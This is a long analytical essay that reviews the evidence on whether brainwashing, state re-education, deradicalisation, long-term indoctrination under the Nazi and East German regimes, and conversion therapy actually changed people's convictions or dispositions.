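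Yet an earlier study in the same programme had found no relation between how well a soldier adapted to the Communist system and how loyal he was to it. A man could be good at self-criticism because it kept him out of trouble. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi compare him to a child who obeys the rules at school to please his mother. The soldiers studied were in American custody and had reasons to hide any loyalty, which may have hidden a relation. But the result is what we would expect if the army mainly taught soldiers to say the right things.

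At the end of the war these prisoners could return to Communist China or go to Taiwan, where the defeated Nationalists had set up their government. This choice looks like a perfect test of their convictions. According to Jacobs's *Chinese Soldiers as Prisoners in Korea*, 14,066 of about 21,700 Chinese prisoners refused to go back. That is 65%, compared with about 0.5% of the surviving American prisoners. On the face of it, thought reform had failed with about two thirds of the men who had lived under it.

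But many of the prisoners had not lived under Communist rule for long. During the civil war, whole Nationalist divisions had surrendered and joined the Communist army, some changing little more than their cap badges. The prisoners also chose under pressure, according to Jacobs, in compounds where Communist and anti-Communist prisoners had more or less resumed the civil war. A man in a compound run by one side could not safely say that he preferred the other.

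Prisoners also had reasons unrelated to ideology for choosing either way. A man who went home might see his family again, but he also had to explain why he had let himself be captured. Zhang Da, an officer who nearly lost a leg to his wounds, chose China, where the authorities branded him a traitor for not fighting to the death. A convinced Communist who foresaw this might well have preferred Taiwan. The 14,066 refusals show that the army had not secured the loyalty of all its men, but it is hard to conclude anything more precise from them.

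Schein concluded that the effects on civilians were uneven. Visitors to China saw people who looked, spoke and acted alike, and he believed that the programme's idealism had made a strong impression on many of the young. But when Mao invited criticism in his speech about letting a hundred flowers bloom, there was a burst of it. Refugees also said that people often went through study and self-criticism only superficially. Lifton's interviews with Chinese people cannot settle how often thought reform worked, since most of the interviewees had left the mainland, often because they had reacted badly to it. People it had won over would have had less reason to move to Hong Kong.

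### Does it "not work at all"?

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist who argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, called brainwashing a myth in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the Chinese and the Koreans starved prisoners, beat them and made them read Mao, and that "it just doesn't work at all". He thought that two prisoners had gone to China and claimed to be converts, but that they had only wanted to stop the beatings and went back to America as soon as they could.

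He is roughly right about the American prisoners of war but gets the details wrong. Twenty-one men refused repatriation, not two, and they did so after the armistice, when going home would also have ended any beatings. Not all of them returned quickly. Clarence Adams, a Black American soldier, lived in China for twelve years, but that doesn't prove he was a convert, because a Black man in 1953 could have had other reasons for not wanting to return to the United States.

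"Not at all" is too strong a claim about thought reform in general, because a handful of people from the Peking prison still held their new views years later, in a country where those views could only harm them. Mercier's own theory explains these cases quite well. He says that exhausted or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds, and that either a good argument or trust in the person making it can get someone to accept a claim that conflicts with what he already believes. Starvation and lectures provide neither, but a prisoner in the Peking cell had a rough version of both, since he came to trust his cellmates and heard arguments built on principles he already accepted. Exhaustion may have made him desperate for a solution, but it didn't determine which one he accepted.

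Lemov (2025), by contrast, treats brainwashing as real. Her example is Patty Hearst, who was kidnapped by a guerrilla group in the 1970s and then robbed a bank with her kidnappers on camera. At Hearst's 1976 trial, four experts testified that her captors had done to her what the Chinese had done to prisoners in the Korean War. Hearst said that she had "accommodated" her thoughts to theirs. Lemov observes that people can see brainwashing without recognizing it, since the victim appears to be acting freely.

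If a person who seems to act freely may still be brainwashed, claims of brainwashing are hard to test. Outsiders need some other sign of it, and the most useful one is what happens after the pressure stops. Captors can clearly change what some people say, do and perhaps believe while holding them, but changing what they believe afterwards is much harder. Some of the disagreement over whether brainwashing exists comes from using one word for both effects.

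The same dispute arose over new religious movements. In the 1970s many parents believed that the Unification Church, whose members were known as "Moonies", had brainwashed their grown-up children. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, had collected figures on the question. In *Religious Movements* (1986), she notes that psychiatrists and psychologists tended to support the parents' view, often relying on Lifton's book, while sociologists tended to reject it.

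Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of the Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979, where they were exposed to the supposedly irresistible techniques. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of her earlier book in The Spectator (1984) says that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential recruits at about the same time got very similar results.

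If the technique were irresistible, far more than four in a hundred guests would have become full-time missionaries. That rate is still high for a weekend event. But these guests had already agreed to come, so some of those who joined were probably looking for something like it. Barker had no comparison group of equally curious people who never attended, so there is no way to tell how much the workshop itself contributed.

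It also wasn't a test of thought reform, because the guests could go home on Sunday, although the hosts flattered them and hardly left them alone. Barker's figures are evidence against the idea that a skilled persuader can convert almost anyone in a few days, but they don't show what years in a cell would do.

Some parents used coercion themselves, hiring "deprogrammers" who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced the faith. According to Barker, people who left this way condemned the movement far more harshly than those who walked out, so former members' accounts depended partly on how they had left. Many other kidnapped members went straight back, more fanatical than before and no longer speaking to their parents. Most would probably have left on their own if their families had waited.

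## Do state re-education and deradicalisation programmes change convictions?

The Westerners who left Peking's prisons went home to countries that rejected what their captors had taught them, and most of the conversions faded. A government can avoid this problem by monitoring people after their release, as several have done with captured militants, or by controlling a whole country for years, as the Nazis and the East German Communists did. Surveys taken long after both regimes fell give some idea of how much of their teaching lasted.

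Programmes can aim for deradicalisation, where militants give up the beliefs that justify violence, or disengagement, where they stop taking part in it. Only deradicalisation changes convictions, but disengagement is much easier to observe.

### Former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka

From 1983 to 2009, the Tamil Tigers fought to create an independent state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority. After defeating them, the government sent the people it identified as Tigers to rehabilitation centres. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Combatting Violent Extremism and Terrorism in Asia and Europe* puts the total at about 12,200. *Deradicalizing detained terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018) measured what happened to some of them. The McCain Institute, an American think tank, describes the study as one of the only empirical studies of its kind, if not the only one.

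Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* reports that detainees could take classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, and that they received counselling and mentoring from successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars. In *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues explain why this might help. They argue that people often turn to violent extremism because they want to matter, and that a fighter who finds another way to matter needs the cause less. If so, the programme keeps the detainee's deepest value and changes his view of how to satisfy it. This is close to what Kelman called internalisation, and much less ambitious than what the Peking prisons attempted.

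The study compared 490 former Tigers in the full programme with 111 who had access only to a minimal version. Both groups answered questionnaires at the start and end of a year, with five questions on support for violent extremism and eleven on feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for extremism fell over the year in the full programme, and by more than in the minimal one. Both groups had lost the same war, so defeat alone cannot easily explain the difference. A second study compared 179 former fighters who had been through rehabilitation with 144 similar Tamils who had never joined the uprising, and found that the former fighters were less extreme.

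The detainees had strong reasons to produce these favourable results. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a critique from a Tamil diaspora organisation, points out that centre staff were present while the researchers collected their data. Detainees had no lawyers and did not know what would get them released, and some families paid bribes to get relatives out. United Nations investigators named eight of the centres as places where torture or sexual violence occurred. One of the study's co-authors had reportedly led the programme, and another had advised on it.

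A detainee in that position would try to work out which answers the staff wanted. A year of classes and mentoring would make this easier, so the larger change in the full programme could reflect better knowledge of the right answers. The comparison with other Tamils has a similar weakness. Ilankai Tamil Sangam reports that many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received unannounced home visits, so they had more reason than their neighbours to sound moderate. Some had probably never been extreme. By the government's count, only 1,351 detainees had been leaders or had taken part extensively in operations, and many of the others were conscripts or had spent a few days with the Tigers at the end of the war.

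Fear didn't stop everyone from expressing extremist views, though. People who had kept in touch with other former fighters expressed significantly more extremism than those who hadn't. The contact may have sustained their convictions, or people with stronger convictions may have been more likely to stay in touch.

Even honest answers would leave some doubt about what had changed. XCEPT (2022), a British-funded research programme on conflict, considers the evidence of success in Sri Lanka good but warns that the success followed the Tigers' total military defeat. A woman who concludes that the war is lost may change her mind about violence as a method and still want a Tamil state as much as ever. Webber and colleagues themselves thought that people who kept their old ties might become radical again if the call for a separate state revived.

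### Why low reoffending is weak evidence

Most programmes don't use questionnaires and judge success by reoffending. This can be misleading if few people would have reoffended anyway. If 5 in every 100 released militants would commit another terrorist offence without any programme, a programme that had no effect could still report a 95% success rate.

A real fall in reoffending wouldn't prove much about beliefs either. A released militant may give up violence because the police are watching him, because he is forty and has children, or because his organisation no longer exists. Speckhard (2020), who studies terrorism, notes that many earlier terrorist groups were already fading when their members went through such programmes, whereas al-Qaeda and ISIS have kept their appeal. Someone who has stopped believing in the cause may also return to it for money or out of loyalty to a brother. CREST,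 a British centre for research on security threats, sensibly advises programmes to treat a change of attitude as only one of several routes to disengagement, so a programme may succeed without changing anyone's convictions.

Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, found no consensus on what counts as success in reforming a terrorist, or even on what reform means. In 2022, XCEPT judged that none of the studies it examined met the gold standard of scientific research. It proposed a different standard for counterterrorism research, which requires extensive interviews with many participants and practitioners and more than five years of follow-up. Studies rarely meet that standard either. Even a study that did might not show what caused a change, because the standard doesn't require a comparison group.

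### The camps in Xinjiang

The largest recent attempt at re-education is also the one outsiders know least about. From 2017, the Chinese government detained Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other mostly Muslim peoples in camps across Xinjiang, in the country's north-west. Outsiders commonly estimate that a million or more people were detained. The government called the camps vocational training centres and said they prevented terrorism and religious extremism by teaching Mandarin, the law and job skills.

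Under a 2017 telegram to officials, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the "China Cables", staff had to lock the dormitories, cover them with cameras and prevent escapes. They also had to encourage confession and repentance, and give each detainee points for ideological transformation, study and discipline. The points affected rewards and release. Detainees had to stay at least a year, and local officials had to keep watching them after they left. In 2022, the UN human rights office found reports of torture in the camps credible and said the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

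The authorities wanted to change what detainees thought, and they used a score to measure whether they had. But the staff who gave the scores also controlled the detainees' food, family contact and freedom, and detainees had to score well to go home. When officials announced in late 2019 that all the trainees had "graduated", this showed at best that the trainees had complied, whether or not their beliefs had changed.

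No independent evidence exists on what the detainees came to believe. Researchers cannot interview them privately in Xinjiang, where a wrong answer could endanger both the detainee and their relatives. Former detainees who have spoken freely did so abroad, and like the refugees Lifton met in Hong Kong, they are probably the people whose convictions the programme was least likely to have changed. A fall in religious practice wouldn't show that detainees had changed their beliefs, because people who still believe may stay away from the mosque out of fear.

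### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

Researchers can get around this problem by surveying people after the regime has gone. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006, in which Germans answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7. By then, respondents had lived for half a century in societies that officially condemned Nazism. Like the detainees in Sri Lanka, who had reason to hide extreme views from the staff, they had some reason to hide anti-Semitism from an interviewer, so those who expressed it anyway are more believable.

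The researchers called people "committed anti-Semites" if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 years old when the war ended, met this definition. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the researchers found that the rate in this group was 5.8 percentage points higher than among everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. People born in the 1930s also scored 0.35 points higher on the average of all seven questions, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The differences shrink to 3.9 percentage points and 0.20 points if the comparison includes only people born before 1950.

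People born in the 1920s, who were 16 to 25 in 1945, also held more negative views of Jews than average. The women were more likely than average to be committed anti-Semites, but the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men had died because they volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had especially high casualties. In support, they found that fewer men born in the 1920s had survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity.

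Germans born before 1920 also lived under the Nazi regime, but most were already teenagers or adults when it began, and in the surveys they were less anti-Semitic than those who grew up under it. This is the main evidence that age mattered, but the youngest of this older group were 77 by the end of 1996, and people who live that long may not be typical of their generation.

Schools seem to have made children more anti-Semitic than broadcasting did. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic its children became. But schools and the Hitler Youth reached practically every child, so there is no unschooled group for comparison, and the case for schooling rests on ruling out other explanations. School also can't explain much about a child born in 1939, who was 6 when the regime collapsed. The researchers reply that even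 preschool children favour their own group, and that memoirs describe indoctrination at 5 and 6. Parents are another possible influence. An earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), found evidence that anti-Semitism passed from parent to child.

The indoctrination also worked best on children whose neighbours already agreed with it. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme had stood in German elections. By the 2015 paper's estimates, growing up under the Nazis added about 4 percentage points to the share of committed anti-Semites in towns where these parties had won no votes, and about 8 points in towns where they had averaged 10% of the vote. The Nazis had total control of the curriculum, but they still depended partly on what families and neighbours believed. Roughly nine in ten children in the worst-affected group did not grow up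 to be committed anti-Semites, although many of them may have kept milder prejudices.

### East Germans after reunification

Communist East Germany lasted much longer than the Nazi regime. Its split with the West had nothing to do with what people on either side wanted, so Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) treated the division as a natural experiment in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, with West Germans as the control group. Germans in a large panel survey said whether the state or private forces should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, family life and the need for care.

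In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say the state should be responsible for people's financial security, according to the 2006 draft by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. If it kept narrowing at the same rate, East and West would agree 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their answers, and a third from older people dying and younger people entering the survey.

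That forecast turned out to be optimistic for most of the questions. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added answers from 2017 and found that progress had slowed sharply. On support for the sick, for example, East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely to favour the state, and the gap had closed by only 1.5 points in 15 years. At that rate, it would take

$$\frac{9.8}{1.5/15} = 98 \text{ years}$$

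after 2017 for it to disappear. The same calculation gives 144 years for old age and 208 for people needing care, though the gap on unemployment was due to close by 2025. These figures are really a way of expressing how slow the change was, and nobody should plan around them.

The slowdown was even clearer among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap on unemployment fell by 6.8 points in the whole sample but by 0.5 points among these people. East and West were still converging on this question, mainly because the population was changing. Some of the convergence also came from West Germans growing more favourable to the state. Griaznova (2025), in *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution*, argues that both sides may move in such convergence.

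A preference for state pensions is not quite a value, since it may reflect self-interest or a belief that private insurers are unreliable. The East was poorer after 1990 and received large transfers from the West, and adjusting for these removed about a quarter of the original gap. East Germans' experiences after reunification could matter too. *How to explain the German East–West divide* notes that many studies attribute East Germans' lower satisfaction with democracy to a widespread sense that the West has disadvantaged them. Someone who lost a factory job in 1991 might want a stronger state for that reason, regardless of what he had been taught under Communism. But adjusting for income and unemployment did not remove the gap, and East Germans who had lived longer under Communism favoured the state more, while in the West older people favoured it less.

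### Age at exposure and the surroundings afterwards

The East German results fit the common view that children absorb values easily and adults do not much less well than the Nazi results do. Among people born after 1975, East Germans were only 3 to 11 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour the state. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points, depending on the question. This older group had grown up in the same country as their Western counterparts and were at least 14 when it was divided, so most of the difference probably arose in adulthood.

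This is much larger than anything the volunteers in personality studies achieved, although the measures are not directly comparable. It also took 45 years, during which the state controlled the schools, the press and nearly every job.

A survey of people born in East Germany can't separate the effect of age from that of length of exposure, because the number of years each person spent under Communism equals their age in 1990. People born before the division are more informative because they all lived under Communism for the same 45 years but started at different ages. If early exposure were decisive, those born between 1931 and 1945 should have ended up further from West Germans in their views than people born earlier. They did on some questions, but on others the oldest group differed most.

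Selective migration could account for part of this. Around 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked the state may have been especially keen to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln answered that if migration explained everything, the people who stayed would not have changed their views after reunification, but their views did change between 1997 and 2002. This is still evidence against migration as the whole explanation, but it is weaker than it was because views barely changed after 2002.

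The effect of surroundings is just as hard to isolate. Reunification gave East Germans new laws and employers, but most kept their relatives and neighbours. Those who moved west left them behind too, and the gap between their views and West Germans' was less than half as large as for those who stayed. But the movers were younger (34 on average, against 45) and may have been less attached to the state before they left. If new neighbours were still influencing them, their views should have moved closer to West Germans' between 1997 and 2002. They did not, though the influence may have ended by then.

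Immigrants to West Germany are a further test, because they were too few to change the views of the people around them. Griaznova followed four groups from 1997 to 2002. Turkish immigrants moved towards West German views on support for the sick, families and people needing care. Polish immigrants began close to West German views and moved closer, perhaps partly because the Poles who chose to come already held such views. Most immigrants from Russia and Kazakhstan were ethnic Germans with a legal right to settle, so self-selection should matter less for them. Their views changed more slowly and less evenly, and moved away from West German views on support in old age. Each of these two groups gave only about 140 answers, so small changes would have been hard to detect.

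The Nazi case does not cleanly separate the effects of age and surroundings either. In towns where the indoctrination had worked best, even people born after 1975 were more anti-Semitic than those elsewhere. Someone who had learned to hate Jews at school in such a town could keep hearing the same opinions from neighbours for life, whatever the government said. But local opinion alone cannot explain why people who had been children under the Nazis were especially anti-Semitic, because people of other ages lived in those towns too.

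Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under Communism. Those with at least one East German parent tended to be more favourable to the state, clearly so on two of the five questions. After accounting for parentage, they found that being born in the East made no detectable difference. Fewer than 900 people answered, so the estimates are rough. They suggest that family may shape people's views more than the rest of their surroundings, and reunification left families in place.

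## Did conversion therapy change sexual orientation?

Political re-educators had to judge whether people's convictions had changed by what they said and did. The doctors and psychologists who tried to make gay people heterosexual could also measure arousal, and they published dozens of studies in the 1960s and 1970s. Probably no other attempt to change such a deep disposition has been tested in so many trials. Many of the patients badly wanted to change, unlike the prisoners in Peking.

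Homosexuality is not a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association removed it from its manual of mental disorders in December 1973, and the World Health Organization followed in 1992. The treatments matter here because they show how far anyone can alter a strong and lasting disposition. Sexual orientation is a disposition of that kind rather than a value. The value involved was often the religious belief that led a person to seek treatment.

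Researchers call conversion therapy "sexual orientation change efforts" (SOCE), which include prayer and support groups as well as professional treatment.

### Orientation and identity

In 2007 the American Psychological Association, which is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, set up a task force to review the evidence. Its report, *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), distinguishes sexual orientation from sexual orientation identity. Orientation is a person's pattern of attraction, arousal and romantic feeling towards men, women or both. Identity is how the person understands and labels that pattern, and which groups they belong to because of it.

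A man who is attracted only to men might join a church group for people who want to change their orientation, stop sleeping with men, call himself heterosexual and marry a woman. His identity and behaviour would have changed, but his orientation might not have.

Many of the early studies measured sexual arousal, which is closely related to orientation. This research dwindled after 1973, partly because behaviour therapists came to see the methods as inhumane, and an American Psychological Association task force found no rigorous trial after 1981. When researchers returned to the subject around 1999, they mostly recruited people through religious groups and therapists who promoted change. They asked these people to describe themselves now and in the past, and the answers often mixed attraction with the labels people used and the groups they belonged to. For example, a man who believes that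 God is healing him may call himself heterosexual as an act of faith. The task force concluded that much of this later research may have measured identity rather than orientation, obscuring what can and cannot change.

### The aversion experiments

The best early trials tested aversion therapy, in which a therapist tries to attach an unpleasant feeling to same-sex attraction. In a 1969 study by Bancroft, men looked at photographs of nude men and fantasised about sex with men while a gauge recorded their erections, and Bancroft gave them an electric shock when it registered a response. Each man went through at least 30 sessions. Other therapists induced nausea with drugs or deprived patients of food and drink. Some tried hypnosis, and a few doctors used brain surgery or implanted electrodes.

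Adams and Sturgis reviewed the results in 1977, and the American Psychological Association reports their figures. In the controlled studies, 34% of 179 men showed less arousal to men after treatment, but only 18% had less sex with men. Arousal to women increased in 26%, and 8% went on to have sex with women. Uncontrolled studies reported much better results. In those with the weakest designs, 68% of 47 people showed reduced arousal, twice the rate in the controlled studies.

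Even the 34% is probably too high. "Controlled" nearly always meant that the researchers compared one treatment with another, so nobody knows how many of these men would have changed without any treatment. The percentages also leave out people who quit. Of the 37 studies for which Adams and Sturgis looked at this, 31 lost between 36% and 58% of their participants. If the controlled studies lost people at those rates and none of the people who left had changed, the share of all starters with reduced arousal would be between

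$$0.34 \times (1-0.58) \approx 14\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.34 \times (1-0.36) \approx 22\%$$

Some dropouts may have changed, but the losses could be large. Callahan and Leitenberg enrolled 23 men and analysed only six, because seven refused treatment, two dropped out and eight gave inconsistent readings at the start.

Only one experiment compared treated men with untreated ones. In 1974 Tanner gave electric shocks to eight men and left eight others untreated. Eight weeks later, pictures of men aroused the treated group less than the untreated group, though not every treated man had changed. The two groups had sex with men equally often. The treated men reported more fantasies about women and had sex with women more often than before treatment, but pictures of women did not arouse them any more than before.

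Sixteen men are too few to settle much. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with *n* people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least

$$d \approx \frac{4}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 1.4$$

standard deviations. That is nearly four times the average improvement in personality scores after therapy. Tanner could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. He did detect a change in arousal, so the effect in the laboratory was probably large, and it still had no visible effect on what the men did outside it.

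The effects also faded. In a study by Birk and colleagues, five of the eight men who received shocks reported weaker feelings for men after treatment, but only one had reduced arousal at the long-term follow-up. Three years later, two of the study's 18 men were avoiding sex with men.

The men who changed had usually felt some attraction to women from the start. In Bancroft's study, three such men had a lasting fall in their interest in men, while the men with no initial attraction to women showed no lasting change. This makes the successes reported in early studies harder to interpret, because many of the patients had slept with women before treatment and some had wives. Bisexual patients who gave up male partners may have changed only their behavior.

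### What aversion did to desire in general

A successful treatment would have lowered arousal to men while maintaining or raising arousal to women. McConaghy, who ran several of the experiments, found that aversion therapy was much less selective.

The American Psychological Association interprets McConaghy's work as a sign that aversion therapy may lower sexual arousal indiscriminately. In his 1969 study of 40 men, some became less aroused by everything he showed them. About 16% became more aroused by women, but 5% became more aroused by men. In a 1972 experiment, the men's physical response to pictures of men fell, and those who had initially responded to pictures of nude women responded less to those too. In another study, one of 46 men lost all sexual feeling and left.

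This is a serious failure of specificity, and we might expect it, since a man who has learned to associate a laboratory with electric shocks will probably be too anxious there to respond to much. A therapist who measured only his response to pictures of men would mistakenly count the treatment as a success.

Some of the drop may not have been a change in desire. Men can suppress an erection on purpose, or make themselves respond to pictures of women by thinking of something else, so physical measurements can be faked, though less easily than self-reports. McConaghy himself distrusted reductions measured by the usual gauge, which records the circumference of the penis. Four of the experiments included men whom courts had referred for treatment, often after convictions for homosexual acts, and these men had a strong reason to produce readings that showed a change.

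The task force concluded that lasting change in orientation was uncommon. A minority of men could reduce their arousal in the laboratory for a while, but few studies gave strong evidence that this carried over into daily life.

### People who said they had changed

Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who had been instrumental in removing homosexuality from the list of mental disorders, published the best-known later study in 2003. He studied 200 people who said they had changed from homosexual to heterosexual, and concluded that therapy could help some highly motivated people change.

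Spitzer chose people because they reported a change, so his study could not give a success rate. Those 200 people might have been the successes among 400 who tried, or among 40,000. He also relied on their memory of how they used to feel. People tend to remember their earlier selves as worse than they were, especially if they expected to improve. They also tend to overrate anything that took a lot of effort, and more so if it was unpleasant.

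Nine years later, in *Spitzer Reassesses His 2003 Study of Reparative Therapy of Homosexuality* (2012), Spitzer accepted that the main criticisms were largely correct and that he could not tell whether his participants' accounts of change were true. He apologised to the gay community for making unproven claims, and to anyone who had wasted time on such therapy because of him. Spitzer withdrew his conclusion, but the journal left the original paper in place, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial homosexuality “reparative therapy” paper staying put despite author’s regrets*.

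The psychologists Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse regularly assessed 72 men and 26 women over six or seven years, so their study relied much less on participants' memories. The participants had sought help from Exodus International, a network of Christian ministries. The Christian Post's *Peer reviewed study adds validity to claims of sexual orientation change* gives the results for the 61 people whose outcome the researchers could classify. Of these, 23% reported "conversion" to a heterosexual orientation and 30% reported stable chastity.

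Chastity is a change in behaviour, not orientation. That leaves about 14 conversions, or one in seven of the original 98. The evidence for them is the participants' own reports. Exodus also sponsored the research, according to The Christian Century's *New 'ex-gay' study lauded by right but faulted on methods* (2007). Still, this is better evidence than Spitzer's, and 14 people describing such a change after several years should not simply be dismissed. Some may have been bisexual, and some people's attractions shift without any effort. The study had no comparison group of similar people who weren't trying to change, so nobody can say how many of the 14 changed because of Exodus.

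Dehlin and colleagues recruited participants differently and got much worse results. They surveyed current and former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church) who had felt same-sex attraction. According to Sex and Psychology's *Are religiously motivated people able to change their sexual orientation*, 73% of the men and 43% of the women had tried to change. The most common method was "personal righteousness", which meant praying more, reading scripture or going to church more often. Others tried counselling, psychotherapy or support groups. Most users of each method rated it as either ineffective or more harmful than helpful. This survey also relies on participants' memories, and people who have left a church may judge its remedies harshly.

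The most revealing of these surveys is *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects* by Sullins (2026), who defends the therapy. Sullins analysed answers from 183 people who said they had moved away from same-sex attraction, behaviour or identity. All who answered reported slight or no same-sex behaviour after the change, but only 39 of 101 men had gone from high to low same-sex attraction. Most of the men had therefore not made that shift, even though Sullins had recruited them for having changed.

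Men who had been to therapy related to their sexuality made the shift less often than men who hadn't (39% against 55%). Among men whose therapist had tried to change their attractions, the figure was 31%. These differences could easily be due to chance, and perhaps men with stronger same-sex attractions were more likely to seek help, but the figures don't support the idea that therapy caused the men's changes. Women made the shift far more often (44 of 50). Sullins found that therapy helped them, but the comparison group contained only five women. Women's attractions also appear to be more fluid than men's, so some of these changes might have happened without therapy.

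### Objections to the task force

Joseph Nicolosi, who had practised what he called Reparative Therapy for 25 years, strongly criticised the 2009 report. In *APA Task Force Report*, Nicolosi (2009) complained that all six members of the task force were activists in gay causes and that the Association had rejected every practitioner of the therapy who applied to join the task force. He named five rejected applicants, including himself, Jones and Yarhouse. He argued that people who had given up hope of changing themselves would want to discourage others.

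A more balanced panel would have been easier to trust, but its membership doesn't change the fact that only one early experiment had an untreated control group, which anyone can check. Nicolosi's list of respectable researchers who had found evidence of change included Spitzer, who changed his mind three years later.

Nicolosi also accused the task force of a double standard. He said it demanded complete success from conversion therapy, even though therapists treat narcissism and addiction, from which patients rarely recover completely. The American Psychological Association did not demand complete success. The 34% who showed reduced arousal counted as improved even if they were still attracted mainly to men. The task force required evidence that the treatment had caused the improvement, as is normal for any therapy.

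His third complaint was that the task force had ignored the successes. He wrote that even one real success should have made it ask which method had worked. That question is reasonable, but a single case can't answer it, because the person might have changed without the method. The task force did discuss people who felt that SOCE had helped them. Some had found a community, or had learned to live by their faith while ignoring or tolerating their attractions. The task force judged that ordinary support groups could provide the same benefits without promising a new orientation.

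Other defenders say that the old trials are irrelevant. *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* presents today's efforts as voluntary, mostly religious, and free of shocks or other aversive techniques. This is a fair point about harm, since we can learn little about the dangers of conversation and prayer from the effects of shocks. But it is not evidence of success, because nobody has shown in a controlled trial that the gentler methods work. The task force said that it could not conclude whether recent methods were effective.

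The UK government's *An assessment of the evidence on conversion therapy* (2021) reviewed 46 studies and found no robust evidence that the therapy can change sexual orientation. It described randomised trials as practically and ethically impossible. Such trials were possible in 1974, but few researchers would now randomly assign people to a treatment that may harm them and that they don't medically need. The best experiments will therefore probably remain the existing ones, which are small and old and mostly tested electric shocks.

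On 31 March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors discriminates based on viewpoint when applied to a counsellor's talk therapy (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*). The case concerned free speech, and the Court did not find that the therapy works.

### A study by people from both sides

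In *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination*, Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026) gave a better answer to Nicolosi's complaint about bias. They deliberately assembled a team of conservatives and liberals, religious and non-religious, gay and straight. The team included Yarhouse, whom the Association had turned down, and Lee Beckstead, who had sat on the task force. They published their questions and methods in advance, which made it harder for either side to pick the results it liked.

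The team surveyed 315 current and former Latter-day Saints in 2022 and again in 2024. About three quarters had tried to reduce or eliminate their same-sex attractions or behaviour. In 2022, 43 were still trying or had stopped within the past year, and the team compared them with the rest. Everyone rated their attraction to men and to women on a seven-point scale in both years, so the study did not rely on asking people whether they had "changed", a question that invites a hopeful answer.

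Average same-sex attraction rose by 0.04 points among people who had been trying to change their sexual orientation and fell by 0.03 among those who had not. Attraction to the other sex fell by 0.02 points in the first group and rose by 0.18 in the second. None of these differences was statistically significant, and trying to change made no detectable difference to sexual behaviour either.

The study was small, but the scores varied little enough for the result to be informative. Based on the published figures, the margin of error on the difference in same-sex attraction is about 0.27 points either way, so an average benefit of more than about a fifth of a point over two years is unlikely. A few individuals could still have changed, and some of the group may have done little more than avoid temptation. Only 57% of the people surveyed in 2022 responded again in 2024. Most participants already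 called themselves gay, lesbian or bisexual, so the survey probably missed people who thought they had succeeded.

Most people in the sample had given up trying to change their orientation. Of the 43 who were trying or had recently stopped in 2022, only 16 were still trying or had recently stopped two years later. All the participants had been baptised into the Church, but by 2022 about half no longer identified as Latter-day Saints. The survey doesn't show why they left, and it recruited partly through gay and lesbian networks, which would attract former members. But their leaving suggests that when a value conflicts with a deep disposition, the value may be what changes. People had usually grown up with these values, and no therapist had set out to remove them.

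### Harm

The early researchers rarely set out to measure harm, but they sometimes reported it. Bancroft judged that the treatment had harmed half the men. Four in ten became depressed, and others became anxious, impotent or suicidal. In the experiment where one man lost all sexual feeling, two others became severely depressed.

Evidence on more recent methods comes mostly from surveys. Blosnich and colleagues used a nationally representative sample of gay, lesbian and bisexual Americans. They found that people who had been through sexual orientation change efforts had twice the odds of ever having thought about suicide, and 88% higher odds of a suicide attempt that caused minor injury, compared with people who had not. Twice the odds is less than twice the risk. If 25% of the people who had not been through these efforts had thought about suicide, twice the odds would mean that 40% of those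 who had been through them had done so.

These figures don't show whether the distress or the SOCE came first. Parents who learn that a teenager is suicidal may send him to a therapist or a pastor, and SOCE would then be a result of the distress. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, made this objection and compared people's current condition instead. He argued that those who had tried and failed to change did no worse than others on behavioural measures such as self-harm and alcohol dependence. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in a commentary on that paper, replied that his solutions to the problem were flawed and did not support his conclusion.

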